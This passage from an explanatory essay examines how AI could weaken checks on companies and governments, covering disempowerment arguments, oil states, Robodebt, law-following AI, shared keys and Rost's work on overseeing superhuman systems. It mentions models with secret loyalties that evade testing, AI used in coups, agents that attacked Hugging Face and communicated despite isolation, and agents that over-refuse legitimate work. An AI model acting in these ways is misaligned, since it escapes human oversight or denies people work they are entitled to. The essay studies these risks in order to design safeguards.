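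European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. If a whistleblower is dismissed, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The rules also protect whistleblowers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time. The EU doesn't pay rewards either.

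The American laws would have done little to protect an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August. The Medicare breach was probably neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of SB 53. Even in a more serious incident, the laws protect employees who report to company managers, colleagues with power to investigate, or state or federal authorities in the United States, but not those who report to Services Australia.

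## Checks on companies and governments that need fewer people

Whistleblower laws only help while a company has employees who can see what it does. Rulers and chief executives also depend on other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can slow the work down, refuse to do it or leave. Several writers argue that much of accountability rests on this dependence, and that AI could end it even in countries that keep their courts and elections.

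### People who can refuse

In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him and sent the army in anyway. A refusal stops a ruler only if he cannot find enough people to replace those who refuse.

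Employees can have similar power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But employees do not always use this power to hold their bosses to account. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and brought back a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments and economies working in their interest both through deliberate choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, and by being needed. Because governments have relied on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, they have had reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful organisations look after people who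 make them money or who could threaten their hold on power.

Forums depend on people who are willing to refuse orders, such as soldiers, though a soldier who refuses is not a forum himself because nobody has to explain anything to him. For example, a court that rules against a president needs officials who will carry out the ruling and police who will not arrest the judge.

### How AI could weaken this check

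Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so because people deliberately steer them, and because they need human labour and thought.
3. If they need less human labour and thought, people will have less influence over them.
4. Where economies and governments already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
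5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. A company that has replaced its workers can spend the extra profit on lobbying for weaker labour laws.
6. If enough of these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. The third claim is the most important. It is also the most open to dispute, because people can vote whether or not they have a job.

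The Intelligence Curse focuses on money. Suppose a government spends £100,000 educating a child who later pays £250,000 more in tax as a result. If AI does her job instead, the government gets nothing back and will pay for her schooling only if someone powerful wants it for another reason. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of average government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The essays predict that this share will rise as wages shrink, until governments care mainly about the companies that pay.

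Hadshar (2025) worries in *Extreme power concentration* that power could pass to a small group of people. Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers, and its managers have to keep them willing to work. With an AI workforce, a small group could run something as large without persuading anyone. If one developer automated its own research, it might also pull far ahead of its competitors. Hadshar describes how such a group could turn this advantage into political control by seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, or undermining other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

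The most direct route is a military coup. An army might train its AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone might also give the systems a secret loyalty that testing does not reveal, or hack many of them at once. The Moscow plotters would not have needed the Alpha officers if they had controlled enough armed machines.

These arguments differ on who would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that organisations run by AI could end up pursuing goals that no person chose. Critics ask how the owners would lose control, since shareholders today often know little about what their companies do and still collect the profits. Hadshar's version has fewer steps to defend. In it, a person is still responsible, although others might be unable to hold that person to account.

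### What oil states show

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to figures quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*. Equatorial Guinea had a similar resource income per person, but infant deaths there fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman.

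The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research the essays draw on, attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Rulers who had reason to fear a revolt spent oil money on their people, while those who felt safe kept it. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

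Researchers disagree about how strong the general pattern is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Oil states therefore show that a government can neglect its citizens when it does not need their taxes, but not that it will do so. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that AI would also help rulers detect and crush revolts, removing the threat that Eibl and Hertog think made some oil-state rulers generous. Oil states cannot be used to test this argument, because they all still rely on human soldiers and officials.

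### Property, competition, elections and access

People can have income and influence without working if they own things. Imagine an economy that produces £100 billion a year, of which workers receive £60 billion and owners £40 billion. If AI tripled production but halved wages, workers would receive £30 billion and owners £270 billion. A 20 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise £54 billion. If the government gave it all to the workers, they would have £84 billion, £24 billion more than before.

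Paying for this would be easy if the owners could not block the tax. Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, that people who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and these people would have no taxes to withhold in return. Property that people own directly would protect them better, but only while courts enforce their claim to it.

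Competition gives customers alternatives, so if ten developers sell similar models, none can set prices alone or decide what everyone may know. Hadshar accepts that competition could spread AI's benefits widely, especially if no developer gains a runaway lead. But competition also pushes companies to replace the staff who might object. If other banks automate their lending and cut their rates, the nurse's bank may have to dismiss its loan officers too. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a government, which has no rival police force inside its own borders.

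Elections provide a stronger objection. Retired people do little taxable work, yet democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. A majority without jobs could likewise vote for a share of the profits from AI. Hadshar answers that events might move too fast for elections every few years to influence, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. Votes also matter only if officials count them honestly and the army obeys the winner, and AI might replace some of those officials and soldiers.

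Widespread access to AI could give ordinary people more power to resist companies and governments. A tenants' group with a good model could check a landlord's accounts or prepare a lawsuit it could never have afforded before. This helps less if the landlord has a much better model and a thousand times the computing power.

All these arguments also depend on how much work AI can take over, and how soon. Hadshar cites researchers' estimate of a 50 per cent chance that AI can perform every human task by 2047. Respondents to the same survey put the 50 per cent date at 2116 when asked about automating every occupation instead, so the answers depend heavily on the wording. But a government could escape this check long before either date, because it only has to replace the people whose refusal would stop it.

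### Seven kinds of accountability

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask who should hold the powerful to account when there is no world government. In their delegation model, the people who entrusted someone with power may judge how she used it, while in their participation model, the people affected by her decisions may. A bank's shareholders can rely on the first model, but the nurse can rely only on the second.

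Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability. They were not writing about AI, so the last column applies their list to an organisation that no longer needs its staff's cooperation.

| Mechanism | How it works | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors dismiss or discipline subordinates | Control over the software, but none over the person at the top |
| Supervisory | A board or legislature oversees an organisation | The legal powers, but with fewer staff to question |
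| Fiscal | Funders demand accounts and withhold money | Little, if the organisation earns its own money from AI |
| Legal | Courts order someone to obey the law or pay | The judgment, if someone will carry it out |
| Market | Investors and customers leave | Pressure on anyone who still needs capital or sales |
| Peer | Similar organisations criticise or stop cooperating | Pressure on anyone who still needs partners |
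| Public reputation | A bad name costs support and standing | Little, if the holder of power no longer needs support |

None of the seven checks disappears automatically. A company with no employees would still need electricity, chips, customers and a legal right to operate, so suppliers, customers and governments could make demands of it. Governments are harder to restrain because they can tax, seize supplies and change the law.

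Keohane's earlier article *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* stresses that people need both information and the ability to impose sanctions to hold power to account. Replacing staff with AI can reduce both, because a clerk who could refuse an instruction could also pass it to a journalist.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how public accountability coped when a government automated its officials' work. Staff used to investigate by hand when tax records suggested that people on benefits had earned more than they declared. From 2016, software divided a person's annual income equally between 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the software found a discrepancy that the person could not disprove, they received a demand for repayment.

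A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and truthfully declare no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The method was simple arithmetic, not AI, but it let the agency go from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Public servants designed the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took it to cabinet in 2015. Government lawyers had already advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer mentioned a change in the law. Morrison rejected the finding.

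According to Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts testified before the royal commission.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging would be unlawful |
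| 2015 | A pilot begins |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging cannot prove a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone and concedes a test case |
| May 2020 | It promises refunds |
| June 2021 | A court approves a settlement that includes A$112 million in compensation |
| July 2023 | The royal commission reports |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another A$475 million in compensation |

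The scheme ran for 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. That ruling decided only one person's case, and an ordinary appeal could cancel one debt while the software went on producing thousands more. The agency did not appeal the ruling, so it never had to defend averaging before a court. Two women, with help from a legal aid service, later brought the Federal Court cases that forced the agency to address whether averaging was lawful.

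Individuals faced consequences later still. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. He could not penalise those who had left. The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then criticised the anti-corruption commission's head for taking part in that decision despite his conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission opened an investigation.

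Robodebt only partly supports the dependence argument. The agency still had thousands of employees, and some objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in writing that the scheme was producing false debts, but they did not stop it. With automation, managers no longer needed officers like her to approve each debt. Courts and an election eventually held the government to account, which the staff could not do. The government responsible for the scheme had little reason to set up a royal commission, but the Labor Party promised one and set it up after winning power in 2022.

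### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If software replaces the human officials who carry out orders, it could have a duty to refuse illegal ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the law on human agents to reach a similar rule, that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it serves unless that would break the law.

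*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives reasons to design AI agents to treat the law as binding instead of relying on punishment. An owner may not want to design an agent so that penalties cost the owner money, people may be unable to disable a very capable agent, and the threat of a penalty may not influence it. An agent that treats the law as binding would obey without such a threat.

A legislature could enforce such a rule against a government by refusing to pay for any military or police system until an independent body had tested how it responds to illegal orders. Commanders could still retrain the system after the test, so the body would have to control later changes too. A ruler with a loyal legislature could also legalize such orders before giving them, so the safeguard would work better against a sudden coup than against a government that slowly rewrites the law.

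Many unlawful orders are also harder to recognise than an order to attack parliament. Robodebt's managers had some legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and an agent that accepted it would have sent the demands. An agent that refused whenever the law was uncertain would hold up a lot of legitimate work. For programmes that affect thousands of people, it would make more sense to require a court to rule on whether they are lawful before the agent starts.

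### Shared authority over the most capable systems

Another approach is to prevent any one person from controlling the most capable systems. Changes to a system's goals could require approval from three of five keyholders, who might be the developer, a regulator, a court, a legislative committee and an allied government. A president who controlled two of them would still need a third. Secure hardware could block the system from running without enough keys, so the keyholders would enforce the rule themselves.

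The lock only works if nobody can copy the system onto hardware that lacks it. Hadshar's fictional scenario shows how formal power-sharing can fail. A company holds three of the nine seats on a national AI council, but it also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Its executives come to dominate the council because the other members see only what the company's systems show them.

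The Intelligence Curse warns against placing all advanced AI under a single national or global authority, because whoever captured that authority would control both the economy and the technology. It favours spending public money on defences against AI-enabled attacks instead, so that governments have less reason to centralise. A small group of keyholders could become such an authority unless its members answered to different institutions.

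In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among four kinds of actor: people, governments, businesses and AI systems. They argue that some AI systems already wield power of their own, without claiming that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. Their framework could help lawmakers notice where that power accumulates. But an AI system that a company can retrain at will is not an independent check on that company, so lawmakers should be slow to count it as one.

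### Disclosure of who may instruct a system

Governments and developers could publish which offices can give an AI system orders, change its training or switch off its safeguards. If a defence ministry's list showed that one adviser could do all three, a parliament could object before anyone abused that power. Where the details are secret, a committee of legislators with security clearance could inspect them.

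Auditors could compare the list with the system's records, and courts could punish false statements. The committee would need the power to block funds to check a head of government, because publicity might not be enough. The list also cannot reveal a model's secret loyalty to someone, since that person would not appear on it. Finding such a loyalty would require tests of the model and independent checks on who trained it.

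### Limits on what governments may do with AI

Legislatures could ban particular uses, such as AI-only armed units or the constant monitoring of political opponents. They could also require human officers to command any force used inside the country, so that some people could still refuse orders. The European Union's AI Act already bans some forms of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses that matter most for a coup.

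Courts can enforce such limits only if they learn about violations and officials obey their rulings. Suppliers can also refuse to let a government use their AI for certain purposes. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A refusal can slow a government down, but the government can punish the supplier or buy from another. Voters also did not choose the supplier to set limits on the state.

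### Independent AI for courts and legislatures

A court that must judge an automated benefits system needs the means to examine it. If a ministry's AI produced 10,000 pages of evidence overnight, a judge with two clerks could not check them. The judge would need her own models, computing power and technical staff, preferably from suppliers the ministry does not use. With access to the raw records, a parliamentary office could have run a few hundred Robodebt cases through the averaging method and found the error within days.

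Legislatures control their own budgets, so they could create such an office without asking the executive, but they could also abolish it. The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide independent technical advice, then stopped funding it in 1995. A law that guaranteed several years of funding would make a new office harder to close, though a determined majority could repeal it.

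### Wider ownership and access

People who own a share of AI companies would keep an income and a vote at shareholder meetings after losing their jobs. Governments could give every citizen shares, or build a national fund and distribute its profits. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they stop depending on their citizens and lose the incentive to do so.

The form of ownership affects who can enforce a claim to the money. Alaska invests part of its oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017 because residents had no right to money that the legislature had not validly set aside. Shares in each resident's own name would have been harder to take away, although people in need might soon have sold them to the rich.

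Broad access to models has the advantage of being harder to undo than the other proposals, since nobody can easily take back a released model that people can run on their own computers. But criminals can use such a model too, and a government or company could still reserve the newest models and most of the computing power for itself unless competition authorities and courts prevented it.

### Can people judge a system far more capable than they are?

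Most of these proposals assume that people can tell whether an AI system is behaving properly. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would happen if they couldn't. He imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, with legal authority over one task, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. People may suspend or abolish the system and must regularly renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job.

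Rost compares the AI system with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor, and replace her when her term ends. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, the other two checks still work, but each requires legislators who can judge how well the bank has done. Rost argues that if legislators cannot judge the AI system's performance, all three checks will weaken together.

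Checks that make independent mistakes could catch far more failures than checks that rely on the same expert. Suppose three checks each miss one serious failure in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same failure only once in 1,000 cases. If they all rely on one expert who understands nine failures in ten, all three will miss the same one in ten.

Rost tests the imagined system against six requirements. Limits on its authority would tend to weaken, because legislators would be tempted to hand more tasks to a system that performed well, and relying on a single system would leave everyone exposed if it failed. He thinks better institutional design might solve both problems. He sees no such solution for legitimacy, because citizens cannot accept reasons they cannot follow, or for freedom from arbitrary power, because even a kind ruler dominates people who cannot resist.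 He thinks technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and of correcting the system, though the checks that provide accountability could still fail together.

If people cannot follow the system only because engineers lack the tools to see its reasoning, better tools may help. But if no human could understand the reasoning, seeing all of it would not be enough.

Rost considers the objection that his conclusion is built into his method, since he applies tests designed for human rulers to something defined as far beyond humans. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which suggests that not everything fails them. This does not fully meet the objection, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so those checks fail by definition. Whether any real system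 will reach that point, and in which tasks, is still an open question.

People can often check an answer they could not have produced. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer. Rost accepts that authority over tasks with checkable results would be easier to defend. A treaty inspection might qualify if human inspectors could visit the sites the system named, though they would have more trouble finding the violations it missed. Economic policy would be even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

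Other AI systems could help with the checking, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement would probably need several with different goals. These systems would have to be independent in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated anyway. Systems trained by the same company on similar data might also share its blind spots even if they never communicate.

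Finally, a parliament can question the minister who gave the system its authority instead of trying to hold the system itself to account. It can ask how she tested the system, which decisions she let it make, and whether anyone could still switch it off. If she replies that nobody could test it, the parliament can hold her responsible for using it anyway.
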